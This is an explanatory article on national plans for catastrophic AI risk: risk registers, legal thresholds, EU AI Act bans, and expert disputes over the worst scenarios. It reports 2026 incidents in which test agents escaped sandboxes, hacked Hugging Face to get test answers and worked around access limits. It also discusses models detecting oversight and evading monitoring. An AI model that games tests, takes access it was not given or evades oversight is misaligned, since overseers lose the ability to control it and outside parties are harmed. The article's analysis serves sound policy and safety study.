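# National plans for managing catastrophic AI risk

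## What is a national plan for catastrophic AI risk?

A national plan for catastrophic AI risk is a country's plan for how it will try to prevent disasters caused by artificial intelligence (AI) and respond to any that occur. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass casualties, very large economic loss or lasting loss of human control. Officials are mostly concerned about frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision.

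Few countries have a single document called a national plan for catastrophic AI risk. Most have laws on AI developers, executive orders and cyber security rules, added over time to an older emergency system that officials built for floods, epidemics and terrorism. Anyone who wants to know what a country would do about an AI disaster has to read all of these together. They are not always consistent, because different departments, and in federal countries different levels of government, wrote them in different years.

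### How states plan for rare, severe events

A fire service can use last year's count of fires to decide how to staff its stations. Governments have no such count for a disaster that has never happened, so they rely on expert judgement, which they feed into a regular process. Britain is a useful example because it publishes a good deal about its process. Its *Resilience Action Plan* (UK Government, 2025) describes the process and covers emergencies of every kind.

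A national plan begins with a register of risks. British officials keep a classified National Security Risk Assessment, which they revise several times a year and submit to eight standing panels of outside experts, whose job is to challenge conventional wisdom. A public version, the National Risk Register, leaves out only a few highly sensitive areas. The register covers acute risks, which may need an emergency response. A separate analysis covers chronic risks, slow pressures such as climate change that make emergencies more likely or worse. AI could reasonably belong in both. For example, a cyberattack on a hospital is an acute risk, and the hospital's growing dependence on software that its staff cannot work without is a chronic risk that makes an attack more damaging.

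Every risk in the assessment has a lead department, which plans for it and rehearses the response. The Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, shares the lead on the most serious risks, those that could affect the whole of society. Assigning a lead is easy to get wrong for AI risks. For example, the health ministry, the cyber security agency, the police and whichever ministry deals with technology companies would all have some responsibility for an attack on hospitals by AI agents, and each could assume that another is in charge.

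An all-hazards plan complements the plans for particular risks by providing equipment and procedures that are useful in any emergency. The UK Government argues for this approach on the grounds that nobody can predict exactly how a risk will unfold. Examples include emergency alerts to mobile phones and a National Situation Centre that can draw on more than 700 data sets at short notice. The approach is appealing for AI because a hospital ward that has lost its patient records needs much the same help whether the cause was a flood, a botched software update or a hostile AI agent.

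Exercises test the plans, but there is disagreement about who should review the results. The UK's public inquiry into COVID-19 recommended an independent statutory body. The government agreed that it needed more outside scrutiny, but insisted on keeping responsibility for its own preparations and chose panels of experts under an outside chair instead. Britain's record lends some support to the inquiry's position. The country had been developing its risk assessments for well over a decade when COVID-19 arrived, and the government concedes that it was still less prepared than it should have been. The government also acknowledges that no common method exists for measuring a whole nation's resilience. A country can therefore have a risk register, lead departments and regular exercises and still be unready, with no reliable way of finding out beforehand.

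### Prevention, defence and resilience

The measures in a plan do one of three jobs. Prevention stops people from building, releasing or using a dangerous AI system. Defence blocks or weakens a harmful act by an AI system or by people using one. Resilience is the ability of institutions and services to absorb harm, keep working and recover. Officials often use "resilience" more loosely. The British definition includes anticipating and preventing trouble as well as recovering from it, so it covers all three jobs.

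In a hypothetical attack, a criminal gang uses AI agents to steal a hospital network's records, lock its computers and demand a ransom. Prevention happens months earlier, at the company that develops the model. The company tests whether the model can break into networks, trains it to refuse such work, watches for customers who try, and guards the model's parameters against theft. A government can require any of these measures or forbid the model's release.

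If that fails, or if the gang uses an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public, so that anyone can run and alter copies), the hospital must rely on its own defences. These are mostly routine: fixing known software flaws promptly, requiring more than a password to log in, separating the office computers from the machines on the wards, and having staff watch for unusual network traffic around the clock. If the agents get past these defences, the harm depends on whether the hospital kept copies of its records offline, whether nurses can run a ward on paper, whether ambulance crews know where else to take people, and how fast technicians can rebuild the system. Patients may die before the system is rebuilt, and resilience consists largely of making that period shorter and less deadly.

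Expected yearly loss is roughly the number of attacks a year, times the share that succeed, times the damage from each success. Prevention lowers the number of attacks, defence lowers the share that succeed, and resilience lowers the damage. With made-up figures of 20 attacks a year, one success in ten and £30 million of damage per success, the expected loss is £60 million a year. Halving any of the three figures halves the loss, so in this simple model it hardly matters which of the three jobs the money goes to.

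In practice it matters a great deal, because each measure reduces only part of the danger. If half the attacks rely on open-weight models from abroad, even the strictest law on domestic developers would prevent only the other ten, and the loss would fall to £30 million. If the government then paid for enforcement by cutting the hospitals' offline backups, and the damage per successful attack doubled as a result, the loss would return to £60 million.

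Putting everything into resilience fails for a different reason. Backups and paper charts work well after a ransom attack, less well in an engineered epidemic, and hardly at all if people permanently lose control of a powerful AI system, since recovery depends on someone still being able to switch it off. The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats its three figures as independent. A new model that finds software flaws quickly would raise both the number of attacks and the share that succeed, at many hospitals in the same week, and the neighbouring hospital that had agreed to take diverted patients would be affected too.

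Real budgets are also lopsided. The UK Government committed £4.2 billion over three years to flood and coastal defences and more than £1 billion to high-containment laboratories. The flood money may be well spent, but it does not protect hospital computers from attack, and in the same plan the government acknowledged that the cyber resilience of the country's critical infrastructure was not keeping pace with the threat. Its cyber security agency received almost 2,000 reports of attacks in 2024, of which 90 were significant and 12 of the highest severity.

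### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The same hospital outage could have different causes. In the gang's case, the cause is misuse, meaning that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. In an accident, nobody intends harm. For example, the hospital's own AI agent, told to free up storage, might delete the archive of scans. In a loss of control, an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop it. For example, an agent might escape a company's test environment, take over the hospital's servers to run copies of itself, and reinstall itself whenever technicians remove it.

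The categories of risk overlap. In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) attributed accidents to failures of robustness (an unusual input makes the system malfunction), specification (the system pursues a goal subtly different from the one its developer intended) and assurance (people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs). Loss of control might begin with a specification failure in a very capable, poorly monitored agent. In the findings of their 2025 law on frontier models, California's legislators named just two broad sources of catastrophe, malicious use and malfunction, and listed loss of control among the examples (statute archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

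Causes matter most for prevention. The threat of prison may deter a gang, and checks on customers may catch it, but neither would have saved the archive of scans. The natural remedies there are testing and requiring human approval before any irreversible step. Preventing loss of control is harder because it requires making systems reliably do what their designers intend, and Janjeva and colleagues noted in 2023 that no known method ensured this. Once the screens have gone dark, the cause matters less for a while, because hospital staff may not know it for days and have to look after patients regardless. It matters again when technicians must decide whether restoring the system would let the intruder back in.

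### The lifecycle approach

A plan can be organised by the stages of an AI system's life, as that same 2023 paper recommended to British policymakers. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank concerned with extreme risks, published the paper that August, a few months before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety. At the time, researchers worried about present harms were arguing with those worried about distant ones over which deserved attention, and the paper's framework could cover both.

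Janjeva and colleagues divided the life of an AI system into design, training and testing; immediate deployment and use; and longer-term deployment and diffusion through society. They placed dangerous capabilities and misalignment (a system's departure from its designer's intentions) in the design stage, and accidents and malicious use in the deployment stage. The long-term stage covers harms that no single failure explains. For example, routinely delegating decisions to AI may erode judgement that people rarely need except in an emergency, such as the hospital staff's ability to run a ward without software.

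Their main principle was to intervene where a risk first arises and to build resilience in case prevention fails. They adapted it from environmental impact assessment, where planners rank the ways of dealing with a harm. The argument for acting early is that a general-purpose model can go into thousands of products. No regulator will foresee every dangerous use, so some rules have to apply to the model before anyone deploys it.

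The paper's framework does not quantify or compare risks, so it leaves open how to divide a budget. Despite the paper's title, none of its nine headline recommendations concerns backup systems or emergency response. They cover model reporting, incident analysis, watermarks, licensing, liability and similar measures, and nearly all would apply to the firms that develop or deploy AI. The recommendation closest to the hospital's needs calls for "red lines" in critical infrastructure, which would bar autonomous agents from functions such as power supply.

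### What counts as a catastrophe in law

Lawmakers have to state how bad an outcome must be before special duties apply, and their thresholds differ widely. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adopted the same definition when it rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley (2026).

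Both states started with a higher threshold. An early California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 has a threshold of more than 100 people, and the Assembly's September 2025 analysis has 50. New York's first version used the term "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. The same summary gives California's figure as 50 or more deaths but omits injuries, which could easily outnumber deaths in a real attack. The drop from 100 to 50 looks like ordinary legislative bargaining, and neither definition ties the number to a finding about AI.

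The European Union's AI Act defines two relevant terms in the European Commission's *Article 3*, and neither definition specifies a number of casualties or a sum of money. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left both definitions unchanged.

| Law and term | Harm to people | Harm to property | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades control |
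| New York RAISE Act as amended, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Same as California |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No figure | No figure | Specific to the most capable general-purpose models; significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society; able to spread at scale |
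| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | "Serious harm", no figure; includes the environment | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, also qualifies |

"Systemic risk" is the European counterpart of the American definitions, since it describes what might happen. The term is vague so that regulators can apply it to dangers that legislators did not list. A code of practice narrows it somewhat. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. The American state definitions have no category for manipulation. The term "serious incident" covers events that have already happened, which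 must be reported. The law firm Freshfields points out that high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk have separate reporting routes.

Suppose the attack on the hospital network leaves 60 patients dead or seriously injured. In Europe, a single death would be enough to make it a serious incident, even if the attack caused the death indirectly, for example by forcing an ambulance to drive on to the next town. In California and New York, the definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which the gang directed its agents step by step would probably fall outside it, however many victims there were. So would an attack using a model trained with too little computation to count as a frontier model in either state.

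Loss of control, too, counts as a "catastrophic risk" in the two states only if it could lead to harm on that scale. Both laws have a lower tier, the "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, provided this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. Neither law defines "single incident". If copies of one agent attacked forty hospitals in one night and two patients died in each, a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or forty.

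## Which AI catastrophes do governments expect, and on what evidence?

Officials mostly worry about four threats: cyberattacks that AI assists or carries out, biological and chemical weapons built with AI's help, loss of control, and cascading failures, in which one broken service takes down others that depend on it. The evidence is uneven. For cyberattacks, governments have several years of test results and, since July 2026, a series of real incidents. For biological and chemical weapons, they have test results. For loss of control, they have some small examples, and experts disagree widely about what those examples mean. For cascading failures, they mostly reason from older outages that AI did not cause.

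### Threats in official assessments

The British government covers these risks in two public documents. In the National Risk Register, officials score cyberattacks on infrastructure and attacks with chemical or biological weapons, whatever tools the attackers use. AI appears in the Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025, where officials describe risks without scoring them. Loss of control over AI therefore has no likelihood score in the 2025 edition of either document, and the public cannot see how the government ranks it against pandemics or floods.

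The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, addresses the threats more directly. A panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote it with the backing of some 30 governments. The panel found that criminals and state-backed groups were already using AI in cyberattacks. It noted that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with weapons. It judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Panel members disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control was.

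Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, has measured some of these abilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, found that models had caught up with PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024. Making a pathogen in a laboratory takes more than answering questions well, and none of the incidents that prompted governments to act in 2026 involved a biological weapon.

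The cyber measurements are more alarming. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that a model can finish by itself, measured by how long a human expert would take. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that this length had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. At the February rate, the length would grow more than fivefold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold at the earlier rate.

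AISI's two directors went further in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November. They wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human direction, "has come a lot closer in recent months", as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day and spoke of a "dangerous tipping point".

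The letter gives the judgement of well-placed people about systems that do not exist yet, and their hedge deserves as much attention as their warning. It does not strictly contradict Bengio's panel, which was describing the models of early 2026. But the tone had changed considerably in nine months, partly because of what happened in between.

### What AI agents did unprompted

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The test consists of 898 tasks built from real software flaws (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI had weakened the models' usual refusals so that the test could measure how well they hack.

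SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) describes how the models went looking for the answers to their test. They first used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the closed test environment and onto the internet, gaining wider privileges on OpenAI's research systems along the way. They then used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to run code on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and reached the database that held the solutions. This took one weekend, and investigators later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the logs.

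Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Neither company detailed what customer data, if any, the models had exposed. Politicians responded within two days. Members of the US House unveiled a "kill switch" bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*), and a UK parliamentary committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient.

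AISI then had its own incident. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. Agents had attempted one challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. As at OpenAI, the testers had switched off some safety filters. They had also given the agents open internet access. The 8% rate under those conditions is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would misbehave, but the incident shows that the problem was not limited to one company's test environment.

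On 25 September OpenAI announced that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. The information was public, and the company found no use of credentials and no changes to the commission's data or systems. Transluce, an independent research lab, found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had also attempted a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, as Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. Transluce also found rogue activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at sites in five states, though it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

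Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes its Claude models exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on their web access. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. The disclosure nonetheless prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

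The agents acted "unprompted" only in the sense that nobody told them to attack outsiders, and they chose the target and method themselves. People had given them a goal, which at OpenAI and AISI was to hack something. The known harm is far below the thresholds in California and New York law of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The incidents were near misses at most, and some, such as reading public census data in an odd way, were barely that.

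Experts also disagree about the cause. The 420 scientists who signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) wrote that the incidents could show either that developers cannot yet make models behave predictably or that careless security allowed what stronger barriers would have prevented. They wanted work on both problems. OpenAI has moved towards the first explanation. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company explained that it first treated the July hack as a security problem but later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The cause matters for policy because disconnecting a test from the internet would have stopped the July hack but would not work for an agent that needs the internet to do its job. Some of Anthropic's cases also arose in ordinary internal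 use.

### What people did with AI

Cases of deliberate misuse are less exotic and have probably done more harm. In *AI cyber threats*, published in April 2026, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that new models could do work that once required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. By late November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

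Days later, an attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and many other benefits. On 27 November the department announced that it had taken several online services down as a precaution, as Martin (2026) reported in *British government takes services offline following 'cyber incident'*. The next day it confirmed that the cause was a deliberate attack, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026).

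The DWP said it was paying regular benefits and pensions as normal. But Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*, an entry in an online incident database, records that claimants were still locked out of their accounts on the fourth day, that some reported missed or late payments, and that the department moved 600 civil servants to its phone lines. Burnham told MPs there was no evidence so far of stolen personal data. Investigators had not named an attacker.

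They also had not established that the attacker used AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office reported Burnham's view that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools, but investigations were continuing. His inference is reasonable but weak, because skilled attackers using conventional automated tools can also be fast. Without waiting for the findings, the government ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and promised a national plan for 9 December.

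Burnham also told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If so, November's count was more than six times the monthly average for that period. Some of the rise may come from better reporting, since victims and analysts were more likely to look for signs of AI after ministers' warnings and a summer of headlines. Reporting alone is unlikely to explain a jump of that size, but without a published definition and monthly figures, nobody outside government can tell how much of it is real.

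The attack on the department was also a small, mild example of a cascading failure. After attackers hit computers, officials shut down services to protect them, claimants who could not get online telephoned instead, and staff left other work to answer. In a worse case, the failed service might be electricity or payments, on which nearly everything else depends. The NCSC has told the country to be ready for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and the Bank of England warned of risks from frontier models in the same week as the attack.

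### Scoring an event that has never happened

To give each entry in their risk register a likelihood and an impact, British officials first write a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of the event. They estimate the chance of it happening within two years for deliberate attacks, or five years for accidents and natural events, and place that chance in one of five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, or over 25%. For impact, they estimate deaths, injuries, costs, lost services and other harms, and combine these into a score from one to five.

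The method works well for floods because there are long records of them. For terrorism, officials can at least ask who wants to carry out an attack, whether they have the means and how exposed the target is. No AI catastrophe has occurred in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, but that record is too short to show whether the risk is negligible or enormous. If the chance of a catastrophe had been the same each year, even an annual chance of 53% would have left a one-in-twenty chance of four years without one.

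The impact scale also does not distinguish between death tolls above 1,000, where its highest category begins. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in AI, as putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10%. Spread evenly over time, that is about 2.6% in any five years. The British register, which was built to rank emergencies that a country survives, would score this three out of five for likelihood and five out of five for impact, the same as an equally likely accident that kills 1,500 people.

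Scores also go out of date. If the tasks that attacking agents can complete double in length every five months, they will be about 28 times as long after a two-year assessment period, compared with 8 times as long at the older rate of doubling every eight months. An official who scored the threat using the older rate would badly underestimate it by the end of the period. Britain revises its classified assessment frequently, which helps, but it updates the public register less often. Officials also score each risk separately, so the register is poorly suited to assessing cascades, where the damage comes from several failures at once.

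### The Australian expert survey

Australia has no national risk assessment, so researchers applied the British method to AI. They described the results in *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025). Sixty-four experts in AI and governance assessed five threats: unreliable agents, agents that exceed their authority, misuse of open-weight models, wider access to dangerous capabilities, and loss of control. For each threat, they estimated the chance of at least "moderate" harm (more than nine deaths or more than A$20 million in costs) to Australia within five years, and how severe any such harm would be.

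Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with bioweapons or advanced cyberattacks, was the top priority. The experts put its likelihood at 40 to 50%, with 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage a year. They put the likelihood of loss of control at 10 to 20%, and the researchers compared that risk to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. Between 78% and 93% of the experts rated the government's measures against these risks inadequate.

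Those percentages amount to roughly 50 to 60 people. The researchers do not explain in the article how they found them, which matters more than the small number. People who agree to take a survey about AI threats are likely to be more worried than those who decline, and specialists in a risk tend to think that governments neglect it. The researchers were also advocating policies, since they argued in the same article for rules on AI developers and an Australian AI security institute. This does not show that the experts were wrong, but it does mean that "93% of experts" describes the people who took part, not experts in general.

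The likelihood figures are also easy to misread. The 40 to 50% figure is the chance of an event passing a fairly low bar, either ten deaths or a moderately expensive cyberattack. The figure of several hundred deaths comes from a separate question about severity. Quoting the two together can suggest that the experts gave even odds to hundreds of deaths, which does not follow from the questions asked. The comparison with pandemics has a weakness too, because it sets a survey beside an official assessment that draws on classified intelligence and outside challenge. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026. The same people might give higher numbers now, and they would be judging different government measures.

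### The dispute over extreme scenarios

Estimates for the worst outcomes vary widely, sometimes even for the same person. In April 2024 Hinton put the existential threat at more than 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

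Many researchers think these numbers have no sound basis. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a careful case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet and to spread in a similar way. A model, they argue, gains power when people put it in charge of something, not from its abilities alone, and hospitals, banks and armies hand over control slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They think a system that pursued its goals in dangerous ways would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones, and its owners would fix or withdraw it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is above zero. They would rather governments invest in resilience, which is useful whether or not the risk is real,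 than restrict AI based on a guess.

Some of the evidence from 2026 favours them. The July hack began in a test with weakened refusals and a leaky barrier. The victim detected the hack and used open-source models to investigate it. The total documented harm from rogue agents is small.

The July hack also damages an important part of their argument. OpenAI's models took access to Hugging Face's database that nobody had given them, so human caution about granting access protects people only if the systems cannot get it for themselves. The expectation that small failures will come first is also in doubt. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models have become so good at recognising when they are being watched or controlled that future tests will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave unconstrained. If that is right, a clean test record will do little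 to distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only when watched. The researcher concedes much to the sceptics, including that current models need vastly more data than people do and learn only superficially once trained, but thinks that neither weakness will stop the models' ability to steer the world from growing.

This reply makes it hard to say what would count as evidence of safety, since good behaviour in tests no longer does, and officials cannot plan sensibly around a claim that no observation could weaken. Holding on to power against people who are trying to switch the system off is also much harder than breaking into one company's servers. The incidents show that agents can get past barriers their developers thought adequate, but not how much further an agent could go against a determined response.

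Much then depends on whether small failures keep coming before large ones, and whether anyone notices them. The record on noticing them is mixed so far. Hugging Face spotted the July intrusion quickly but could not tell whose models were behind it. The attempt on the Education Department's site came to light only when an outside lab found it, working partly from data left on the open web. The lab also gave OpenAI new details of the agents' activity.

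## Which AI systems and uses are banned outright?

Outright bans on AI are rare, and hardly any address the threats that officials fear most. The longest list is in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits ten practices. Most concern surveillance, manipulation or sexual abuse. For example, companies may not sell European employers software that detects workers' moods. Article 5 does not prohibit selling a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but other parts of the Act address that danger by placing duties on the model's developer.

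### The European list

Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025 and two since 2 December 2026. The table follows the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Prohibited practice | Exceptions and limits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Covers only serious distortion of behaviour that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | 2 February 2025 |
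| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Same harm test | 2 February 2025 |
| Generating realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person | Explicit consent; edits that do not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown | 2 December 2026 |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | Uses with a defence in national law, such as police investigations and safety testing | 2 December 2026 |
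| Social scoring (rating people over time by their behaviour or personality) | Covers only scores that lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | 2 February 2025 |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Tools that support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime | 2 February 2025 |
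| Building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV | None | 2 February 2025 |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data; some police uses | 2 February 2025 |
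| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Finding missing people and victims of certain crimes; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; locating suspects in listed serious crimes | 2 February 2025 |

The last ban has the most elaborate exceptions. Police need approval from a judge or an independent authority before each use. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop at once and delete the results. Terrorism is the only mass-casualty threat that Article 5 mentions, and it is mentioned only as a reason to relax a ban.

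The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or research and testing before a product reaches the market. It also places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, although crime does not count as a personal activity under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. In the Commission's example, a town that tests facial recognition on volunteers at a street carnival must comply with the Act.

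### Enforcement and fines

National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of ordinary products, enforce most of Article 5. The EU's data protection supervisor enforces it for EU institutions. The July 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore usually oversees a chatbot from a company that trains its own models, while a national authority oversees an employer who buys an emotion-reading tool.

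The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which may not deter an app maker who expects to disappear before a regulator acts.

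Developers who breach their obligations for general-purpose models face a lower maximum fine, €15 million or 3% of turnover. A large company therefore risks a fine more than twice as large for using AI to infer its employees' emotions as for failing to assess whether its model could contribute to a mass-casualty attack. In its guidelines, the Commission calls breaches of Article 5 the most severe under the Act. That ranking makes sense for offences against individual rights, but it poorly reflects how much damage a breach could do.

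Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, a year after the first bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under Article 5. It also described responsibility for enforcing the bans as highly scattered. The AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act more broadly in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

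### The ban on "nudification" apps

The two newest bans followed a public outcry in 2026 over non-consensual nude images made by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported. Lawmakers chose not to forbid the underlying ability, since general image generators can make a landscape or an abusive picture with the same technique.

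A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make the forbidden material. It also breaks the law if anyone could foreseeably and repeatedly get the material out of the system without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union lists examples in the amendment's preamble, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A business or public body that uses a system breaks the law only if it sets out to make the material.

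The Commission is also looking at how people find these apps. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reports that the Commission has sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under a separate law on online services. The Commission's draft guidelines on the new bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so providers must comply before they know exactly how it will interpret "reasonable and adequate".

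### Why the list would not stop a catastrophe

If a criminal gang used AI agents to lock a hospital's computers, almost none of the bans in Article 5 would apply. A lawyer could argue that an AI-written email that tricked a nurse into giving up a password was a deceptive technique likely to cause significant harm. But the gang would already be committing serious crimes, so an administrative fine would add little deterrence. None of the bans covers using AI to design a pathogen or running an agent that people cannot switch off.

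This is partly deliberate. The Commission describes the bans as extra protection against harmful practices that other laws may not prohibit. Murder and hacking are crimes with or without AI, but it was less clear whether an employer broke any law by monitoring workers' faces for signs of boredom. The Commission also says authorities should read the bans narrowly, because breaches carry the highest fines. Member states remain responsible for national security, which would cover many catastrophic threats.

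Dangerous abilities are hard to ban mainly because they are also useful. A model that finds flaws in hospital software helps an attacker break in, but it also helps the hospital's technicians fix the flaws first. Banning the ability would stop both uses. The EU therefore allows such models onto the market and requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce systemic risks.

Even a new ban added to the list might not apply to a system that is still being tested. Article 5 applies when a company sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it, and the Act exempts testing before that point. The July attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test that included an unreleased model, so a ban on autonomous hacking modeled on Article 5 might not have covered it. OpenAI could argue that it was doing exempt research, and a regulator could reply that the exemption doesn't cover an agent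 loose on the internet.

The Commission must review the list every year, but only Parliament and the member states' governments can add a practice, by amending the Act. They banned nudification less than a year after the outcry over it. That speed is useful against a harm made up of many separate abuses, but a ban would come too late for a disaster that happens once.

### Nuclear weapons, and bans outside Europe

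The most direct commitment to prevent AI from being used for mass killing concerns nuclear weapons, but it is a political statement, not a law. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 that also covered actions critical to informing such a decision. Russia did not join either commitment.

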